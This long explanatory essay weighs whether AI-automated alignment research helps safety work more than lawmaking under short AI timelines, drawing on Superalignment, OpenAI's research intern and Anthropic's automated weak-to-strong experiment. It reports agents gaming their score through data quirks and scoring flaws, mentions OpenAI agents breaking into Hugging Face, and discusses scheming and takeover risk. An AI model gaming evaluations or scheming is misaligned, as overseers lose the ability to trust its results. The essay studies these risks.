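# Would AI-automated alignment research help technical safety work more than lawmaking if AI timelines are short?

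## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially future systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. It has two broad parts. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, standards, agreements and company commitments that constrain how people build and use AI.

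A typical alignment research project starts with a suspected fault, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. The researchers write a few hundred questions where the flattering answer differs from the accurate one, count how often the model flatters, retrain it on better answers, and count again with questions they had set aside. Nearly all of this happens on computers. An example from governance is the risk management standard for AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It took four to five years to develop, which Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, considered far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

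Both kinds of work need time, and people in the field disagree about how much remains. Their forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are called "timelines". Here, "short timelines" means the expectation that AI able to do most AI research itself will arrive within about five years. That threshold matters because AI could then drive its own improvement, perhaps very fast, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Two results indicate how capable AI is in late 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can finish, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level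 mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

### The claim in five premises

If AI that can do most AI research arrives within a few years, safety research and legislation may both come too late. The asymmetry claim is that short timelines hurt governance more, because AI speeds up alignment research more than lawmaking.

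1. Time is short: AI able to do most AI research will arrive within about five years.
2. AI can do most steps of alignment research.
3. The slow steps of lawmaking are human-speed steps, meaning steps that AI cannot shorten, such as a vote, a negotiation or a notice period.
4. People can trust AI-produced research enough to use it.
5. So people who want to make AI safe should shift effort towards technical work.

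The first four premises are empirical, so evidence about AI systems, laboratories and legislatures can support or undermine each one. The fifth is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other four alone. Someone could accept that research will outpace legislation and still think that an extra person does more good in a ministry, because few people work there or because the research will go unused unless a law requires its use.

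A search found no published statement of the whole argument; its five premises combine positions that different authors defend separately. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving, comes closest to stating it. She told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that AI will probably be weaker at tasks further from software engineering and machine-learning research. Much safety research closely resembles machine-learning research, and her friends who already get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. She lists policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy among the things AI may do badly. Her views cover most of premise 2 and a version of premise 3, but she worries that AI may lack skill at policy, whereas premise 3 would hold even if AI drafted flawless laws.

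### What a partial speed-up saves

The difference between a skilled AI and a fast result comes down to simple arithmetic. Define the speed-up of a piece of work as the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − p of the original time and the accelerated part takes p/s of it, so

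speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). Better AI can raise that ceiling only by taking over more of the steps.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A research project would take 24 months without AI, and AI does 80% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 1.9 months and the remaining 20% still takes 4.8, so the project finishes in 6.7 months, about 3.6 times as fast. A law would also take 24 months, including 3 for drafting, which AI also speeds up tenfold, to about nine days. Negotiation, hearings and votes still take 21 months, so the law passes after 21.3 months, about 1.1 times as fast. If the deadline is 12 months away, only the research is finished in time.

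Now suppose that people must spend six months checking the AI-produced results before anyone relies on them, and that AI does not speed up the checking. The project then takes 12.7 months and misses the deadline too. It could still meet the deadline with better AI, since speeding up the same 80% of the work sixteenfold instead of tenfold would bring the total down to exactly 12 months. Better AI would not get the law passed in time, because even instant drafting would save only nine more days. To meet the deadline, legislators would have to cut their own 21 months to fewer than 12.

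The result also depends on the deadline. If it is 24 months away, both the law and the unchecked research are finished in time without any help from AI, and if it is 5 months away, neither is finished in time even with that help. In this example, the asymmetry changes the outcome only for deadlines between roughly 7 and 21 months. Short timelines can run to about five years, well beyond that range. A two-year law that a parliament starts on today would be finished within five years, so the claim applies most strongly to governance that starts late or takes as long as the ISO and IEC standard did.

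### How firm the empirical premises are

Informed people disagree widely about the first premise. Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer in the early 2030s, which is a more demanding threshold than doing most AI research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades, because inventing a method, building applications and getting people to adopt them each proceed at their own pace. This is a weaker objection to premise 1 than it looks, because adoption across the economy can be slow while a handful of companies automate their own research quickly. If the slow view is right about society at large, though, legislators would have longer to act before the effects reached most people.

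Most leading AI developers support the second premise. Automating some safety work is one of their explicit strategies, as *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* notes. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith writes that full automation would involve AI systems that generate and criticise ideas, find and run informative experiments, and interpret the results. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human direction.

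How much such an agent could take over depends on the kind of work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research into four kinds. Researchers were already handing well-specified technical work, such as running a known set of tests on a new model, to AI when he wrote in March 2026, and he expected AI to do nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended technical work, such as inventing a test for a new kind of misbehaviour, comes next. The third kind is formalisation, which means turning a vague worry about deceptive AI into a question precise enough to test. He expected researchers to do this about twice as fast by using AI to discuss and challenge their ideas, with no larger jump within 18 months. He suspects that AI would take over judgement about which research directions matter last.

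His sorting shows why using a single p and a single s can overstate how much AI shortens a project. In another purely illustrative example, half of the 24-month project is specified work that AI does ten times faster, a quarter is formalisation that it does twice as fast, and a quarter is judgement that it does not speed up. The project takes 10.2 months, against 6.7 in the simpler version, which leaves less than two months for checking before the 12-month deadline. Africa thinks that formalisation is the main bottleneck in his team's research programmes. By their own account, three of the five have not found the right precise questions. His estimates rest partly on conversations and on benchmarks from early 2026, and he concedes that the quantitative evidence on formalisation is thin. A sudden advance in AI reasoning, or in ways of checking alignment claims, could overturn his estimates.

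*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests getting around part of the problem by first doing a great deal of the alignment work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, the kind it is most hopeful about. The results would then help with safely automating the more conceptual work. This is plausible, but under short timelines, delaying the conceptual work could leave too little time for it.

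The comparison with lawmaking leaves out capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. AI that speeds up alignment research also speeds up capabilities research, and may do so earlier. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario where AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but greatly speeds up alignment research only in 2032, because alignment research lacks clear feedback and depends on new concepts. Carlsmith describes AI labour spent on safety and AI labour spent on capabilities as two feedback loops, and says the first has to outpace or restrain the second. Alignment research could therefore move much faster than lawmaking and still fall behind capabilities research, which is the more important comparison.

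*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the fullest support for the third premise. When technology accelerates and people do not, everything people do at their own pace becomes slower relative to events. The paper illustrates this by imagining a century of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and according to the paper, even superintelligent AI might not shorten that time dramatically. Terms of office and the replacement of leaders add further delays.

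Legislation is only one part of governance, however. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects substantial new federal AI legislation in the United States to be many months or even years away, so it examines what the government can do under existing powers. An agency that uses an existing power skips many of the 21 months in the example. LawAI finds these powers useful in the near term but insufficient for comprehensive oversight. Rules can also go out of date. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI-accelerated progress could make governance frameworks obsolete within months of taking effect.

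Carlsmith thinks AI could help design and carry out better policies on export controls and domestic regulation, and could improve the technology for monitoring compliance with agreements. He also raises the possibility that AI becomes useful for coordination between people at a lower level of capability than it needs for alignment research, in which case it would help governance first. Premise 3 doesn't rule this out. Negotiation is a human-speed step as long as negotiators have to think, consult and persuade, but better analysis or verification might remove some of the problems that prolong it. How much time this would save varies from case to case and can't be inferred from the label "human-speed".

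The fourth premise is about trust. Research also has steps that move at human speed, because people need to check it carefully. Research can mislead because the AI system producing it secretly works against its users, which researchers call scheming. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* stresses that handing safety work over to AI requires, among other things, that the AI is not scheming. Research can also mislead through reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture. One safeguard is a held-out test, which the researcher, human or AI, never sees while developing a method.

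Such a test requires that someone can specify what counts as success. A hard-to-supervise task has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. It is the most consequential example of the problem, since decisions about releasing the system may depend on it. Africa lists writing safety assessments among the tasks that remain fuzzy.

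Cotra said in her 80,000 Hours interview that checking everything AI produces would hold up progress, but that if people stop checking, they may give the AI the power to take over. She thinks this danger extends beyond alignment research. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would also have reasons to do bad work on biological defence, or on tools that help people reason, since a better-informed public might discover its misalignment. By the same logic, legislators who rely on AI for advice would also have to decide whether to trust it, so distrust of AI reduces the speed-up in both alignment research and lawmaking. The reduction is larger for alignment research only because AI could have sped it up more.

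### From speed to a recommendation

Premise 5 raises the question of where an additional person or dollar does the most good. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a research note from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the related question of which timelines people should plan for. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline comes true, regardless of how probable that timeline is. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development.

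| Full automation by the end of | The world at that point | What gains or loses value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Probably a current leading US company; little AI in government; no binding international agreement on transformative AI | Detailed plans that use existing techniques gain, as do investments in today's leading AI companies; outreach to students loses |
| 2035 | Probably still the US, with a substantial chance of China; a decade of AI use across society | Outreach to students gains, as does support for candidates for junior political office, who may rise later |
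| 2045 | The US and China about equally likely to lead; AI deeply integrated into the economy | The same slow strategies gain, and so does building an AI safety community in China |

Forethought's comparison depends on how long a strategy takes to produce results, and both technical safety work and lawmaking include slow strategies. The political example fits the asymmetry claim well, because a candidate for a state legislature needs years to reach an office with influence over AI, and no amount of computing power can speed that up. But student outreach, which often produces technical researchers, is slow for the same reason.

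Forethought's main calculation multiplies how far an effort reduces the risk of AI takeover by how valuable the future would be if no takeover happened. Two contributors separately estimated the value of that future. Their estimates were about 29% and 54% higher if full automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because they see a greater risk of extreme concentration of power in the earlier case. An effort that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore have to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to be worth as much.

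Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately meet that threshold. Funders probably do not, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety until new projects have grown and new researchers have trained. Forethought thinks work to prevent takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work towards the near end and funding towards the far end. For work on improving a future without takeover, it tentatively favours timelines of more than 10 years. The contributors call several of their inputs illegible guesses and say that a slightly different model could reverse the ranking of the 2027 and 2035 futures, so the distinction between kinds of effort is more useful than the percentages.

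Forethought's distinction puts researchers and policymakers in the same category, and the note does not claim that short timelines favour one over the other. But it does give a reason to doubt the optimistic half of the asymmetry claim. If full automation comes early, Forethought expects AI to improve faster afterwards, which would leave people less time to use controlled AI of roughly human ability before far more capable systems appear. Premise 2 depends on the labour of that controlled AI, so short timelines may reduce the help that was supposed to compensate alignment research for them.

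Someone who expects AI to do alignment research well could still conclude that people should work on something else now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends leaving tasks to later AI if it will do them better, and starting early on work that has long delays. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, a manual search for drug candidates today has limited value, because AI will later produce far more of them. Cotra also thinks that in many cases people should specialise now in what AI will find hardest. Applied to the asymmetry claim, this advice reverses premise 5, because the more AI will speed up alignment research, the stronger the case for spending human years on treaties and institutions.

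The reply depends on how human research today combines with AI research later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) distinguishes two possibilities. If AI output adds to human output, today's research will be a small part of the total. If human experience multiplies AI output, because people who know a problem well can direct and judge the AI's work on it, research experience gained today could be ten times as valuable when the AI arrives. Premise 5 depends on something like the second model, which also fits Africa's expectation that execution becomes easy while judgement stays scarce. The tenfold figure comes from a deliberately simple model and is not based on measurement.

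Finished research also has to reach the companies that build AI. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt safety methods and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. That conclusion depends on the post's assumptions about competition. Cotra has a related fear that a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. She considers this failure to redirect AI labour the most likely way for the companies' plans to fail. A law could in principle require companies to put more of that labour on safety, though she doubts that regulators have the technical expertise to enforce it.

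Governance might also delay the deadline, which the worked example held fixed at twelve months. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. In the example, the research that missed the deadline took 12.7 months, so a one-month delay would let it finish in time. Governments would have to secure that delay within the original twelve months, through powers they already held or an agreement they had begun to negotiate well in advance.

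## Plans to have AI do the alignment research, 2022 to 2026

Before any AI could do alignment research, AI researchers were planning to hand it over to AI. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, set out the idea on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The goal was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research on more capable systems. He called this a minimal viable product, the start-up term for the simplest usable version of a product. People would use the system to align its successor, which would help align the one after that.

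Leike's reason was that aligning AI far smarter than people might be too hard for people, while aligning an AI research assistant could be much easier. The assistant would not have to surpass the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not have to be safe in every setting, since it could do research without access to the open internet. His team had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let a company make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

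The proposal relies on ideas being easier to evaluate than to generate. If researchers can pick out the best of a million AI-written ideas, it doesn't matter if most of them are bad. Critics replied that selecting the ideas that most impress reviewers also selects the ones that best fool them. Leike answered that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal, they cannot safely adopt one written by a human either. That is true, but reviewers do not usually choose human proposals from a million candidates, so there is less selection for proposals that fool them.

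Leike also noted that a system similar to the alignment assistant might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, which is the difficulty that matters most if timelines are short. He expected companies to automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case building the assistant would not change the overall pace.

### Superalignment

OpenAI adopted the plan as a company project on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

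To train that first researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and would study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they cannot. It would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only once the evidence convinced other researchers, so the last step would depend on how fast people could assess that evidence.

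OpenAI also said in the announcement that managing superintelligence would require new governance institutions. It set a deadline of July 2027 for the technical work but none for the institutions.

OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024, after ten months, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which supports the anonymous accounts but doesn't confirm the figures.

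The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

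### Planning for AI researchers by 2027

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, thought that AI companies still lacked detailed public plans for short timelines. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagined a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months.

He set two minimum goals for it. The company must protect its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because a thief could run the model without the safety measures. The first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must also not be scheming successfully against its developers. The company would then use that AI largely for safety research and compress 100 years of human work into less than a year. By the speed-up formula, a hundredfold gain requires AI to do at least 99% of the work, which leaves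 almost no room for human checking.

Hobbhahn relies on improved versions of existing tools. He wants developers to keep AI reasoning in text that people can read, to monitor both that reasoning and the AI's actions, and to restrict the AI in ways that would work even if it were scheming. He assumes no scientific breakthrough in alignment, no major international treaty and no large new law in the United States or Britain. He thinks his suggestions are far from sufficient.

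One commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not react in time. The commenter found this plausible but worried that the plan leaves out useful work, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities, briefing senior policymakers and drafting proposals in case a government suddenly wants them. Governments occasionally move fast. The commenter's examples include the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Votes and negotiations still happen at human speed, but alarmed legislators can complete them in weeks, and they are more likely to use a good proposal if someone has already written it.

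Hobbhahn's scenario also depends on government more than his assumptions about legislation suggest, because he expects the US government and military to protect the leading AI project from attack and theft.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that partial progress on research that takes decades keeps its value even for someone certain that AI will take over research within a few years. One of his examples is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Human researchers might need decades to turn it into practical alignment methods, but an incomplete theory gives people something specific to ask a future AI to develop. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument supports governance work less, because AI could complete the text of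 a half-finished treaty but governments would still have to negotiate it.

Several commenters doubted that anyone would use these unfinished agendas. One argued that AI will pursue an agenda only if company leaders assign it or let the AI choose, so researchers would need to win those leaders over in advance. Another replied that outsiders could run publicly available models on any agenda they liked. Others expected companies to keep more of their computing power for their own research, and perhaps to restrict access to their best models.

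The cost of using AI already favours the companies over outside researchers. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the top 10% used at least $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At the median rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000 per researcher. Outsiders can use public models for agent foundations research, but few could afford to use them as heavily as a company's own staff do.

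The AI also has to be trustworthy, and one commenter thought it would not be, and that governance was both necessary and much more tractable than technical alignment. Another guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, because theory takes time away from work on current models or policy, and because a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. Even if the figure is wrong, Nesov's argument shows only that unfinished research keeps some value, and people deciding how to spend the next two years need to know whether it is more valuable than the alternatives.

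### The research intern and its successor

OpenAI set itself new dates in October 2025. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. The second date is eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the first target, a research intern, which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The system planned for March 2028 would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. One reason OpenAI gives for building it is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The Superalignment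 team, by contrast, had meant to build an automated researcher specifically for alignment.

OpenAI chose the target for its AI research intern, defined it and measured the result. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, published by eWeek, notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace. OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the intern needs a lot of help, since people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

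According to the November update, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

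In the update, safety researchers also credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest Astra models, as did researchers in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Researchers in pre-training, where a model first learns from huge amounts of text, said they had developed some solutions together with an AI agent, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news article. This is weak evidence that AI contributes ideas to capabilities research before it contributes them to alignment, partly because post-training also includes some capabilities research.

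Anthropic says in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace. The underlying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower aim than Superalignment had. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Leike and Sutskever's announcement for the idea of automation, but they chose faults, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure, and set aside hard-to-supervise tasks.

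### When the deadline moves

Leike anticipated the main objection to the plan's timing. The same AI can speed up capabilities research at about the same time, so the deadline comes closer while the alignment work is under way.

By November 2026 there was evidence of such an acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it concludes that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

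In the earlier example, a research project took 6.7 months with AI's help, a law took 21.3 months, and the deadline was 12 months away. If AI also doubles the pace of capabilities research from the first day, the deadline arrives after six months, and the research misses it by about three weeks. The table applies METR's central estimate and the ends of its range to these invented projects, and adds a case with a longer deadline.

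| Expected deadline | Pace of capabilities research | Actual deadline | Research (6.7 months) | Law (21.3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | unchanged | 12 months | in time | late |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 9.2 months | in time | late |
| 12 months | 2 times | 6 months | late | late |
| 12 months | 3 times | 4 months | late | late |
| 36 months | unchanged | 36 months | in time | in time |
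| 36 months | 2 times | 18 months | in time | late |

If capabilities research becomes more than about 1.8 times as fast, the 12-month deadline moves so close that the alignment research misses it. But a moving deadline does not always weaken the asymmetry claim. If the original deadline is 36 months away, doubling the pace of capabilities research makes the law late, while the alignment research still finishes in time.

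In the six-month case, better AI could allow the research to finish in time, since the sixteenfold speed-up from the earlier example would shorten the project to exactly six months. But if people also needed six months to check the results, no improvement in AI would be enough.

Halving the deadline may also double-count AI's contribution to capabilities research, because someone who forecasts powerful AI in 12 months may already have allowed for it. METR's estimate compares recent progress with an earlier period and is not a measure of how far any particular forecast should move.

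Other evidence suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. A 35% success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks falls well short of Hobbhahn's timeline, which had AI reliably doing eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026. Naam and METR could still both be right, because agents that fail at most long tasks can speed up a company's research if they are cheap to run and people catch the failures quickly.

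Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic, in the November version of the filing for its planned share sale, warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### Directing AI labour towards safety

Defenders of the plan can reply that developers decide what their AI works on. When AI becomes able to do most research, a company could move it from capabilities to alignment research. If the company in the example did this at the start, the deadline would stay at 12 months and the alignment research would finish five months before it.

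The company would first have to recognise when to switch. In late November, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. But perplexity reflects only pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A company that used perplexity alone to decide when to switch would have missed that progress. METR examined research progress more directly, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how much further the acceleration could go.

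Then the company has to commit the computing power. Superalignment's experience suggests that a promise should specify the amount, the dates and who can insist on delivery. Restricting capabilities work does not by itself move computing power to safety. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in one type of training fell by 59%, but work on other models absorbed about 85% of what this freed. OpenAI concluded that restricted computing power will naturally flow into other uses, so managers who want it used for safety have to assign it to safety work.

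OpenAI has shown that it can move people into safety and alignment work. Documented work in these areas grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers. But growth picked up after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the plan requires this shift to happen before a serious failure. The plan also requires OpenAI to move AI labour into this work, which the 77% does not measure.

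The redirected AI would have to be good at the work as well as trustworthy. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If this is typical, a company that moved its AI from capabilities to alignment research would gain less progress in alignment than it gave up in capabilities.

A company that makes the switch alone risks falling behind, since rivals can keep using AI to improve their models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that Pachocki has said he hopes for a slowdown. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a five-part proposal for AI legislation by early December, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. If companies will redirect their AI to alignment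 research only when a law also binds their competitors, that research will have to wait until such a law passes.

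## Anthropic's April 2026 experiment: AI agents on the problem of weak supervision

Assigning AI labour to alignment helps only if AI can do the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which nine AI agents studied how a weaker AI model can train a stronger one. After five days, the agents scored far higher than two human researchers had after seven. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-wrote Anthropic's report with four others.

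### How a weaker model can train a stronger one

Developers align today's models largely by training them to give answers that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it may stop working when a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can fully follow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever, proposed a way to study that situation before it arises. In their experiments, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor and a larger model that of an AI more capable than its supervisor.

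The researchers first train the small model on questions with correct answers. The small model then answers a new set of questions, getting some wrong, and the researchers train the large model on those answers. They also train a second copy of the large model on correct answers to show the best it can do.

The large model could learn to copy the small one's mistakes. But it may already have learned much about the task in earlier training, in which case the imperfect answers only need to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, it typically closed about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks. A method that trained GPT-4 to be more confident in its answers raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

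The share of the difference that the large model makes up is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (score after weak training − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model gets 80% right when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 65% right after learning from the weak model's answers, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. At 79% the PGR is 0.95, and at 58% it is −0.1, because the strong model does worse than the weak model. A high PGR doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since even with a PGR of 1 the strong model in this example gets 20% of the questions wrong.

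Burns and colleagues list two reasons their set-up may be easier than supervising superhuman AI. First, a future model will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, so it might copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copies a small model's errors. Second, today's models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, but nobody will have written examples of superhuman work for future models to learn from.

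### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small public models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two other tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking code, tested whether methods developed on the chat task worked elsewhere.

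To set a baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. These included training the strong model only on answers the weak model was confident about, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. The best PGR they achieved on the chat task was 0.23.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, with tools for training models and the code for the baseline methods. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. Each agent chose its own hypotheses, ran experiments and decided what to try next, without a prescribed procedure. The correct answers stayed outside these environments. Agents could send their models' predictions as often as they liked to a server, which returned a PGR.

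Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the examples of using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and changing how much weight each training example receives. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 454* that a human assigned the directions, and calls this the only meaningful role people played in the research. This understates the human role, since people also chose the problem, built the tests, supplied the baseline methods and caught the agents cheating.

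The directions made a large difference. A second team of nine agents started without them and soon settled on the same few ideas. According to Anthropic, the team's final PGR was almost triple the human baseline, which puts it a little below 0.7. But Anthropic ran only one team in each condition, so some of the difference could be luck. In smaller trials, more detailed guidance made things worse. Agents with a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments, while agents without one ran quick checks first.

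After five days and about 800 hours of combined work, the team with directions reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and Claude usage cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. The median OpenAI researcher used about that much AI in seven or eight days in October 2026, so outside groups could afford a similar experiment.

Several of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the half of the data where the weak model was most confident, then on all of it with smaller adjustments, and reached 0.68. Another kept only the examples where the weak model's answers matched how the strong model already grouped similar cases, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They also checked whether the agents were just stacking tricks. The methods grew more complex at first, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed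 about the same.

### How well the results hold up

The agents that reached 0.97 could not see the test answers, but they saw their score after every attempt and could keep whatever happened to suit those particular questions. The result is therefore not strictly a held-out one. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method.

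To see how much luck could distort the result, suppose agents submit 100 methods that would each get 70% right in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, the luckiest method would score about 73.6%, assuming the methods' chance errors are unrelated. If the gap between the weak model's score and the best possible score is 20 percentage points, luck alone would add 0.18 to the PGR. That would be a serious error, but it could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

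The agents also gamed the score more directly, by exploiting accidental patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. They sometimes got answers right without using the weak model at all. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The authors had predicted none of these tricks, and when they fixed one weakness the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

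Tests on new tasks are a better check, and their results were mixed. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at judging code, because it relied on the model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new task but could not change the method itself. The 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that the best method did not work only because of quirks in the chat data.

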